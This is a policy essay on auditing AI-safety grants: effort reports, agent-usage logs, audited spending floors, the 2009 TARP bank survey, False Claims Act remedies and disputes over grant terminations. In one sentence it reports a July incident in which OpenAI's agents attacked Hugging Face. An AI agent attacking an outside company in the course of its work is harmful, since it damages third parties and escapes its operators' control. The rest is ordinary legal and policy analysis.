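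Auditors from the US Defense Contract Audit Agency visit military contractors unannounced, ask selected employees what they are working on, and compare the answers with their timesheets. A safety funder could do the same, and could also ask researchers what they were doing the year before.

### How reliable the records are

Auditors have often found effort reports to be poor evidence. The National Science Foundation's inspector general found significant weaknesses in the documentation, certification and accuracy of effort reports supporting about $33 million in research salaries. The recipients may have spent most of that money properly, but the reports couldn't show that they had. In 2008 Yale paid $7.6 million to settle a federal case that included the more serious allegation that researchers had charged all of their summer effort to grants while doing a good deal of other work.

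A missing effort certification is weak evidence of misuse. NSF OIG's *Performance Audit of the Implementation of OMB COVID-19 Flexibilities* (2021) found that staff at the University of Central Florida had not certified their effort for four terms in a row, but the only repayment in that finding was $134 of fringe benefits.

Some universities wanted to abandon effort reports. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which universities and agencies try out ways to reduce paperwork, argued that effort is difficult to measure and that the reports provide limited control and may be expensive, according to NSF OIG's audit of Michigan Technological University. The university was one of four that piloted an alternative called payroll certification. Individual researchers no longer certified their own percentages of effort. Instead, the project's lead researcher confirmed that the salaries charged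 to it were fair and reasonable for the work performed, as described in NSF OIG's audit of a second pilot, at George Mason University.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audited the other two pilots, at Riverside and Irvine. HHS OIG's *The University of California at Riverside's Pilot Payroll Certification System* states in its full title that the system did not provide accountability over payroll charges. But Riverside's old effort reports hadn't always provided the necessary information either. At Irvine, the auditors couldn't reach a conclusion. According to HHS OIG's *The University of California at Irvine's Pilot Payroll Certification System*, the university's accounts and its financial reports to the government differed by about $3.8 million across 666 awards worth $491 million. The difference was less than 1%, but it meant the auditors couldn't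 be sure they had a complete list of salary payments to sample from.

The government allowed alternatives to effort reports before the pilots had been audited. An NSF auditor told a panel that the Uniform Guidance already permitted them, according to COGR, an association of research universities. Payroll certification is probably good enough to catch diversion in a small team, where the lead researcher knows what everyone is doing. It is worse than effort reports for detecting displacement, because the lead researcher's certificate covers only one project's salaries and not the rest of each person's time.

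### Accurate records of an unchanged week

Suppose a researcher earns $200,000 a year and spends half her time on deception tests and half on a coding model. Her laboratory then wins a grant that pays half her salary to cover her work on the deception tests.

| | Safety work the laboratory pays for | Safety work the grant pays for | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the grant | 50% | 0% | 50% |
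| Grant year, if her work doesn't change | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Grant year, if the funded time is all extra | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the second row, her effort report is accurate, and an auditor who visits unannounced will find her working on deception tests about half the time. The laboratory has complied with the grant's use restriction and has $100,000 more to spend on something else.

An official can see this only if she also has the data in the first row. The agreement should therefore ask for time records from the year before the grant. It should also require the laboratory to record time spent on its other safety research separately from time spent on all other work. Otherwise the laboratory can put all the time that the grant does not fund under a single heading.

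Even then, one person's records can mislead. The first researcher's week looks the same whether the laboratory uses the $100,000 to hire another safety researcher, which adds safety research, or an engineer for the coding model, which adds none. The official has to look at the whole laboratory to tell the difference.

### AI agents as research labour

Staff hours are also becoming a worse measure of research, because AI agents now do much of it. Raj reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude could at least do large chunks under close human direction. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

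These figures are rough. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and organised them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were. Anthropic therefore relied on its own model to judge that model's contribution. The index also covers model development as a whole, so the figure for safety research could be higher or lower than 26%.

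Agents can cost more than the person using them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The hypothetical researcher earns about $830 per working day. Agents cost OpenAI less than list price, but a timesheet that leaves them out could still miss most of the resources going into a project. If the researcher spends half her week on each project but uses $200 of agents a day on deception tests and $9,800 on the coding model, her timesheet will show an equal split even though 98% of her agent spending goes to capability research.

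A company could also weaken a safety team without moving any staff, by limiting the team's access to coding agents. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute rather than go three months without the best coding agents. Asked separately about staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team. If those answers are roughly right, a safety team that lost its agents would lose a large part of its capacity with no change in its timesheets.

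Agent-usage logs could fill much of this gap because they can record each agent's project, model, cost and instructions. But a large company produces far too many logs for people to read. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. An auditor would also have to read only a sample, or have a model sort the logs first and then check a portion by hand.

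The official shouldn't convert agent use into researcher hours at a fixed rate. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for serving models, so the same spending can produce very different amounts of finished work. Reporting agent costs alongside staff time, using the same prices for safety and capability teams, is cruder but harder to manipulate.

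### A yearly statement for the whole recipient

To enforce a spending floor, the official needs a yearly statement of the recipient's own safety staff, compute and spending, which an independent auditor has checked against the baseline in the agreement. With the model clause's minimum of 10% of research spending, the invented company's statement might look like this:

| | Year before the grant | Grant year |
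|---|---|---|
| Own research spending | $2.0bn | $2.5bn |
| Own safety spending on staff | $80m | $85m |
| Own safety spending on compute, including agents | $120m | $145m |
| Total own safety spending | $200m | $230m |
| Share of research spending | 10% | 9.2% |
| Required minimum | None | $250m |
| Grant money spent on safety | None | $50m |

The company has spent the whole grant on safety research, and its total safety spending has risen from $200m to $280m. The statement shows that the company is still $20m short of what it promised, even though it could truthfully announce a 40% increase in a press release.

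The auditor should first check that research spending matches the company's published accounts, then trace the safety line items to payroll and compute records. Irvine's audit stalled at the first step. The auditor should also look for people and jobs the company relabelled during the year.

A rise in a company's total safety work doesn't prove that a grant caused it. OpenAI reports that "documented workweeks" on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other work. Growth sped up after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a ministry had given OpenAI a safety grant in January, officials could easily have taken credit for an increase that had other causes.

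Yearly statements also arrive late, so the agreement should require prompt notice when the company closes a safety team or moves more than, say, a tenth of its safety staff to other work. Such changes may signal a cut in safety work but don't prove one. When OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, it moved the members to other teams, where they could in principle have continued similar work. The official should ask where each person went, what they work on now and whether anyone has taken over their old project. The official should also ask about vacancies, because a company can shrink a team by leaving posts empty.

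A company may let an outsider see all this and still keep most of it from the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A funder should ask for the same right for its auditor. The funder also needs the unredacted statement, because it can't enforce a minimum using figures it isn't allowed to see.

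### The 2009 survey of rescued banks

The United States government had a much larger version of this problem after the 2008 financial crisis. By June 2009 the Treasury had provided about $330 billion to more than 600 institutions through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Nearly $200 billion of that went to buying shares in banks to strengthen their finances and support lending. The Treasury didn't require these banks to keep the money separate or report how they used it.

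The Treasury defended this choice in an answer published in the Senate Finance Committee's *Questions from Senator Grassley* (2009). It argued that money is fungible and that a list of uses wouldn't show whether a bank's lending had increased. The banking consultant Bert Ely made a similar point in Marketplace's *Report gets to root of TARP spending* (2009), comparing a bank to a big pot of cash in which nobody can follow one investor's dollars.

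Neil Barofsky, the programme's special inspector general, decided to ask the banks anyway. In February 2009 his office, SIGTARP (2009), wrote to 364 institutions, of which 360 belonged to the share-purchase scheme. It asked each one:

- whether it had kept the TARP money separate from its other funds;
- what it had used the money for so far, and what it planned to do with the rest;
- what it had been able to do that it couldn't have done without the money.

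SIGTARP also asked for supporting documents, including internal emails, budgets and memoranda about how each institution had expected to use the funds, and for a signed statement that the answers were accurate. All the institutions replied, and more than 98% described actual uses. Among the 360 banks, 83% mentioned lending, 43% building up capital, 31% investments, 14% repaying debt and 4% buying other banks. Only 44 had kept the money separate, and their answers were generally no more informative than those of the banks that had mixed it with their other funds.

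The Treasury objected that tracing TARP money to a particular use wouldn't show that the money had caused the spending, because the bank might have paid for it anyway. SIGTARP compared the banks to a family with one current account, which can't say which pay cheque covered which bill but can usually say what a large bonus allowed it to do. It added that outsiders could test many of the banks' answers, for example by checking whether a bank had repaid a loan or bought the securities it named.

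SIGTARP was right that fungibility is no excuse for failing to ask. But confirming that a bank repaid a loan doesn't show that it wouldn't have done so without TARP, so the Treasury's objection about causation still stands. The survey provided little evidence on causation. Only 163 banks addressed what the money allowed them to do or avoid, and 106 of them indicated that they would otherwise have lent less. Most answers didn't put a dollar figure on the difference. SIGTARP hadn't independently verified any of them, and warned that they were too weak for statistical conclusions. The banks also had a reason to emphasise lending, since Congress and the public wanted them to lend.

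Some respondents were still candid. One institution that planned to buy bank branches said it would have done so without TARP. A few AI companies might be equally frank if a funder asked them directly, and an auditor could at least compare a signed answer with the company's budget.

The Treasury tracked banks' total lending, which couldn't show what they would have lent without the rescue. SIGTARP asked the banks about that but had to rely on their answers. A safety funder can combine the two approaches by requiring both the audited statement and a signed explanation of what the grant changed. The most useful supporting documents would be budgets and emails from before the application, when the company had less reason to tailor them to the funder.

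Barofsky (2009) told Congress in September that the Treasury still refused to require recipients to report how they used the money. The Treasury later began its own yearly survey of the banks. A safety funder can avoid this dispute by writing a reporting requirement into the agreement before it pays.

### What staff can tell the funder

Employees may know things that no statement contains. A research manager may have heard an executive say that the grant would free money for the next training run, or may know that the company approved the "new" deception tests months before it applied. Either would be strong evidence of displacement, because it would show what the company planned to do without the grant.

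The agreement should therefore give staff a named contact outside the recipient, as SIGTARP did with a public hotline for reporting fraud. It should also require the recipient to tell its staff about the spending floor, since they can't report a breach of a term they don't know about. American law protects employees of federal grant recipients who report, among other things, gross mismanagement or gross waste of the grant to an inspector general or the agency. British law protects workers who report, through the proper channels, a failure to meet a legal obligation. Displacement may not breach a plain use restriction, so a spending floor makes it easier for an employee to show that she is reporting a breach.

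Contracts can still discourage people from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would stop doing this. A grant agreement should bar the recipient from using any confidentiality or non-disparagement term to stop staff from talking to the funder or its auditor.

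Staff can also be wrong. Someone whose project lost its compute may not know that another safety team gained more, and someone who lost a promotion may have a grudge. The official should treat a complaint as a reason to look at particular records, and should request them in a way that protects the source. At a company with hundreds of safety staff, she can do this by requesting all of a quarter's transfers, but at an institute with six employees, almost any specific question could reveal who complained.

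### Keeping the burden on small recipients low

These checks would be too expensive to require for every grant. An audited statement that cost $100,000 would use 0.2% of a $50m grant but 10% of a $1m grant. COGR, which represents universities, complains that American agencies already ask them to justify expenses that the agencies have authorised, and that the delays and paperwork strain research. COGR has an interest in describing the burden as heavy, but asking for the same evidence twice does waste researchers' time.

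The bank survey shows how much a funder can learn from its largest recipients alone. By SIGTARP's figures, 27 of the 364 institutions had received about 93% of the money, while the 283 smallest shared about 2%. Yet the survey list included both Citigroup, which had received $25 billion, and Freeport State Bank, which was due to receive $300,000.

A safety funder could require the full statement only from recipients with large safety budgets, because they have the most spending that a grant could displace. A small institute could send its ordinary accounts, a one-page list of safety staff before and after the award, and the names of its other donors. A university group could reuse the effort reports or payroll certificates it already produces for other grants, adding one line for each person's unfunded safety research. The funder could also pay for random audits of a few small recipients each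 year.

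## Responding to a breach

Suppose an audit finds that the hypothetical company spent $10m of its $50m grant on training a coding model, and the company's yearly statement shows that it spent $230m of its own money on safety research after promising $250m. An official needs different evidence for each finding, and she can act on the shortfall only because the agreement set a minimum for the company's own spending.

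### What the official has to prove

To recover the $10m, the official has to show that the agreement excluded the coding model, that the company trained it on grant-funded compute, and how much that compute cost. She doesn't have to show that anyone meant to break the rules. If the company claims that the model was for a safety test, the purpose its engineers declared for the training jobs may decide the dispute.

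To establish the $20m shortfall, she compares the audited figure with the minimum, and the company's motives don't matter. Under a supplement-not-supplant rule, she would have to prove what the company would have spent without the grant, and few cases will be as clear as that of Kentucky's readiness classes.

If the agreement contained only a use restriction, the shortfall wouldn't be a breach, because the company would have promised nothing about its own budget. The official could refuse to fund the company again, but she couldn't demand money back.

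The official might also be able to act on a false statement in the application. If a company told an American agency that it couldn't pay for a project when its board had already approved the money, it may have obtained the grant by deception, even if the grant terms never mention the company's own budget. The official would need the company's earlier budget to prove this.

### American remedies, from mildest to most severe

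An American agency usually starts by adding conditions to the grant. It can hold back the next phase of a project until it sees evidence of acceptable performance, or require the recipient to get more decisions approved in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service. It must first tell the recipient why it is adding the condition, what the recipient must do to have it lifted and by when, and how to ask for reconsideration. If a laboratory has mislabelled a few dozen jobs, monthly reports and a better labelling procedure may be enough.

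When added conditions can't solve the problem, the agency can choose from the stronger measures in eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*. It can withhold payments until the company corrects the breach, or disallow costs, which here means refusing to let the company charge the $10m to the grant. If it has already paid, it asks for the money back.

The government can recover money for a broken grant condition much as it could for a broken contract, even without a statute authorizing it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grants -- Breach Of Conditions*, an archived manual for government lawyers. It can also recover payments that the recipient can't support with the required records, so a laboratory gains little by deleting its job logs. The government may have a claim on property bought with the grant, which would help if a laboratory went bankrupt and still owned the chips, but not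 if it had spent the grant on cloud time it had already used.

The agency can also suspend or end the grant, refuse the project further money, or start debarment proceedings. Debarment excludes a recipient from grants and contracts across the federal government, usually for up to three years. It is meant to protect the government from unreliable partners, so a company can contest it by showing that it has replaced the managers responsible for the breach. The eCFR's *Opportunities to object, hearings, and appeals* requires agencies to keep written procedures for all three.

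### The $44m New York grant

An agency may have to demand repayment even from a recipient that acted in good faith. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress provided $125m for New York's Workers' Compensation Board to process related claims. The Department of Labor copied the Board's proposal into the grant agreement, including a "contingency account" to help "other entities". The Board spent $48.4m, including $44m that it passed to two other state bodies to reimburse them for victims' claims they had paid.

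The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that this use of the money did not count as processing claims. The contingency account didn't justify the spending, because a grant agreement can't widen the purpose that Congress set. In *Department of Labor--Grant to New York Workers' Compensation Board* (2005), GAO told the department to try to recover the $44m or ask Congress to approve the spending after the fact. GAO also blamed the department, which had seen itself as a conduit for the money and had never asked what the contingency account was for.

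A payment control worked better than the agreement did. The Board had also asked for the immediate release of $50m that Congress had set aside for a different state fund, because it wanted to move money between the two funds. Congress had limited the $50m to reimbursing that fund's claims, so the federal payment system did not advance the money and the government never had to recover it.

New York had in effect used the $44m to replace money that its own agencies had already spent. If the Board had instead spent the $44m on processing claims, and the state had cut its contribution to the Board by the same amount, the state would have saved just as much. But GAO's reasoning concerned where the federal money went, so it probably wouldn't have covered that case.

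### The False Claims Act

The largest financial penalty comes from the False Claims Act, under which the US government can sue anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. The defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine of about $14,300 to $28,600 per false claim at 2025 rates. If the company billed the agency every month for the coding model's compute and described it as safety research, each bill could bring a fine, but the fines would total far less than triple the $10m.

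The government has to prove that the company knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth, but not that it specifically intended to defraud. In United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu (2023), pharmacies had reported their "usual and customary" prices to federal health programmes without counting the discounts that many customers got. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and their reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the test was what the pharmacies themselves believed. A laboratory that knows its coding model isn't safety research therefore can't defend itself with a reading that its lawyers think of later. If it honestly misread a vague definition, it may have to repay the money but probably doesn't owe triple damages.

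The falsehood must also be material, meaning it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where staff lacked the required qualifications and supervision. Her mother and stepfather sued over the clinic's bills to Medicaid. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false if it describes a service but omits a violation, and the omission makes the description misleading. But it also called materiality a demanding standard and said a term isn't material just because the government labels it a condition of payment.

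If the government keeps paying in full when it knows about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation isn't material. An official who ignores small breaches of a spending floor could therefore make it harder to sue over a large one. She should at least object in writing and reduce the payment.

Using a research grant for the wrong subject can be material. In United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp (2012), the National Institutes of Health had funded fellowships at Cornell's medical college to train researchers in the neuropsychology of HIV and AIDS. A former fellow persuaded a jury that the training had mostly been about other subjects. The Second Circuit upheld damages based on the full grant payments for the years in question, with no deduction for the training the fellows received. A laboratory that diverts most of a project's compute might similarly owe three times the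 whole payment, rather than three times the diverted part.

The former fellow could sue because the Act lets private people bring cases on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the case under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower usually gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the Department takes the case, and 25–30% if it doesn't. A $30m recovery would pay between $4.5m and $9m, so an engineer who knows what the jobs were for has a strong reason to come forward. A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that the whistleblower provisions were unconstitutional, although several appeals courts had upheld them.

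Displacement can lead to a False Claims Act case only if the company says something false about it or hides a debt. For example, the company might certify that it met the $250m minimum when it knew it had spent $230m. The model clause makes the shortfall repayable, so knowingly concealing it could also violate the Act, but a company that reports it honestly only has to repay the money.

### Whether the penalty deters

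Suppose the $10m of diverted compute is worth exactly $10m to the company, and d is the chance that the government detects the diversion and makes the company pay. If the company has to pay k times the amount it diverted, its expected gain in millions is:

**expected gain = 10 − d × k × 10**

The company expects to lose money by diverting the grant only when d, the chance of detection, is greater than 1/k, where k is the multiple of the diverted amount it must pay back. For repayment alone, k is 1, so the company expects to gain unless detection is certain, in which case it breaks even. With treble damages, k is 3, so the company expects to lose once the chance of detection is above one in three.

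| Chance of having to pay | Expected gain with repayment only | Expected gain with treble damages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9m | $7m |
| 25% | $7.5m | $2.5m |
| 50% | $5m | −$5m |
| 80% | $2m | −$14m |
| 100% | $0 | −$20m |

The chance of having to pay is lower than the chance that an auditor detects the diversion. If the auditor has a 48% chance of detecting it, as in the worst case worked out earlier, and the government can prove knowledge and materiality in half of the detected cases, d is only 24%. Treble damages would then not be enough.

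Delay also weakens the penalty. If the case takes five years and the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $30m penalty is worth only about $18.6m when the company decides whether to divert. Deterring it would then require a 54% chance that it has to pay. A company short of compute may also value the diverted hours at more than the government paid for them.

The calculation leaves out the fine for each claim, exclusion from future awards and damage to the company's reputation. For a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors, these could matter more than the damages. Treble damages can also deter too much. A small laboratory might avoid a grant if it feared ruin over a disagreement about one experiment, which is a good reason to reserve treble damages for deliberate breaches.

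The model clause has the same weakness as repayment alone. A company that misses the minimum has to repay only the shortfall, so it could treat the minimum as optional and pay only if someone notices. A funder could require it to repay one and a half times any shortfall that it hid. American and British courts can refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, so the funder would need to be able to justify the extra amount.

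### Recovery under British subsidy law

In Britain, the Subsidy Control Act 2022 lets a public body recover any part of a subsidy that the recipient used for something other than its intended purpose. If DSIT had awarded the invented company's grant, it could recover the $10m, but the Act doesn't triple the sum or reward whistleblowers. Unless the company committed fraud, which other laws punish, the outcome would be close to that in the "repayment only" column of the table.

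This right doesn't help with displacement, because the company did use the subsidy for its intended purpose. That is a little odd, since the same Act requires DSIT to consider before the award whether the company would have paid for the research anyway.

A rival AI developer might challenge the grant instead. Anyone whose interests a subsidy affects can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the decision to award it, and the rival could argue that DSIT had paid for work the recipient was going to fund itself. If DSIT had failed to consider this properly, the tribunal could order it to recover the subsidy. But the rival would normally have only about a month to apply after DSIT published the details, and that deadline would pass long before anyone could see what the recipient did with its own budget.

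### Cutting off funds

Ending a grant is simpler than suing over it, yet agencies rarely do it. Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, examined four common explanations, all concerning grants to states and local governments, and thought that each was weak:

- Cutting off money hurts the people the grant is supposed to help. Pasachoff replied that they may be better off if the threat makes this recipient, or others that are watching, comply in future.
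- Federal agencies should respect the states. She thought it more respectful to hold a state to its agreement, and noted that many breaches come from poor administration and not from a state's policy choices.
- Grant offices exist to give money away and lack the staff to take it back. She replied that some officials do see enforcement as part of their job, and that private lawsuits face serious practical limits too.
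- Politicians will protect the recipient. She answered that alliances shift, so the recipient won't always win.

Pasachoff recommended threatening to cut off funding when the threat can change the recipient's behaviour or show other recipients that the agency is serious. Such threats helped desegregate Southern schools in the late 1960s.

Federal agencies don't owe a frontier company the respect they owe a state, and the public would lose little if the company's grant were cut off. If the hypothetical company had received its $50m under a plain use restriction, ending the grant would eliminate only $5m of safety research. The small institute would fear a cut-off far more, but ending its grant would eliminate $8m of research and might close the institute. Officials may therefore find it easiest to cut off the recipients that would mind least.

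Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90m a day. A company of that size would bring in enough to cover a lost $50m grant in about 13 hours and $30m of treble damages in eight. It may care more about future government contracts, which debarment would put at risk. But a government that depends on the company's models might hesitate to debar it, and the company would know that. Public computing time could be better leverage when compute is scarce, because the government can withhold it without disrupting its own work.

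Staged payments give the official leverage within a single grant. Suppose she pays the $50m in four quarterly instalments of $12.5m and checks each quarter before paying for the next. If she catches the company diverting $10m in the first quarter, it must repay the $10m and loses the remaining $37.5m. Even without treble damages, the company should then expect to lose money by diverting if the chance of detection is above 21%. In the third quarter, with one instalment left, that threshold is 44%. In the last quarter it returns to 100%, so she should hold back some of the money until after the final audit.

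Small recipients often can't wait for their money. The official could pay the institute in advance each quarter and still make each payment depend on the accounts for the previous one.

### When governments misuse the power to end grants

A government can also end grants that nobody has breached. The Trump administration terminated more than $900 million in grants to University of California researchers between January and July 2025, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). Agencies searched applications for terms such as "diversity" and "climate change". Lawyers for the researchers said the cancelled projects included a study of how the diversity of leaves affects aquatic insects. The Education Department ended more than $2 billion of grants in 2025 while the work was under way, according to Stone's *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power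 to Cut Off Grants* (2026).

In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add terms that let them end discretionary grants "for convenience", including when a grant no longer advances the agency's priorities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), agencies must also require recipients to explain each withdrawal of grant money in writing and, where practicable, get approval for it. A safety funder might reasonably want those payment controls. But termination for convenience weakens the incentive to comply, because a laboratory that complies fully can still lose its grant. That risk may also make the laboratory reluctant to hire specialists for a three-year project.

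Researchers who lose a grant have to work out which court can hear their claim. In April 2025, the Supreme Court indicated in Department of Education v. California that claims for unpaid grant money belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court has exclusive jurisdiction over contract claims against the government for more than $10,000, according to Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations And Court Of Federal Claims Litigation* (2025).

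In August 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to medical research. By five votes to four, it let the government terminate more than $783m in grants while the case continued, according to the University of Washington's *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation* (2025). A different majority left in place a ruling against the internal guidance behind the terminations. Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote on both questions, explained in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) that challenges to the guidance belong in a district court and challenges to the terminations in the Court of Federal Claims. Researchers may have to bring the two cases one after the other, and a laboratory may lose its staff before it wins compensation.

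The Court also doubted that the researchers could repay the money if the government won, because they had said they couldn't continue their projects without it. The same problem limits repayment as a remedy against a small safety institute. Once the institute has spent a misused grant on salaries, it may have no money left to repay it.

Later rulings gave recipients more protection. In July 2026 Judge Indira Talwani held that agencies can't end existing grants just because the government's priorities have changed, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials can’t revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules*. The government had relied on a rule that lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Talwani read this as meaning the goals in place when the agency made the award. Larson's *States win suit over Trump administration termination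 of grants* reports that the government can still set new priorities for new grants. The states that brought the case had not challenged past terminations.

In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in the University of California case. That left in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of researchers' perceived viewpoints, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Researchers in that circuit can bring such free speech claims in district court, but ordinary contract claims still go to the Court of Federal Claims. The law is less settled elsewhere. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) notes that the Fourth Circuit lifted an injunction against the same executive orders.

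In May 2026 the White House budget office also proposed changing the rule to let agencies end a grant whenever they decide that doing so is in their interest (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). Recipients would be unable to appeal the decision within the agency (Mondaq, *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards*, 2026). Congress blocked the proposed rule until 11 December 2026. By November, however, several agencies were trying to add parts of it to their own grant policies, according to a coalition letter described in Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

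AI safety grants are vulnerable to this kind of abuse because people disagree about what safety research is. An official who dislikes a laboratory's work on bias could declare it out of scope, and one who dislikes its public statements could look for a small shortfall in its budget. The agreement can make this harder by allowing termination only for listed breaches, giving the laboratory time to correct them, and letting an independent reviewer decide disputes about scope. It should also require payment for work the laboratory properly completed before the grant ended.
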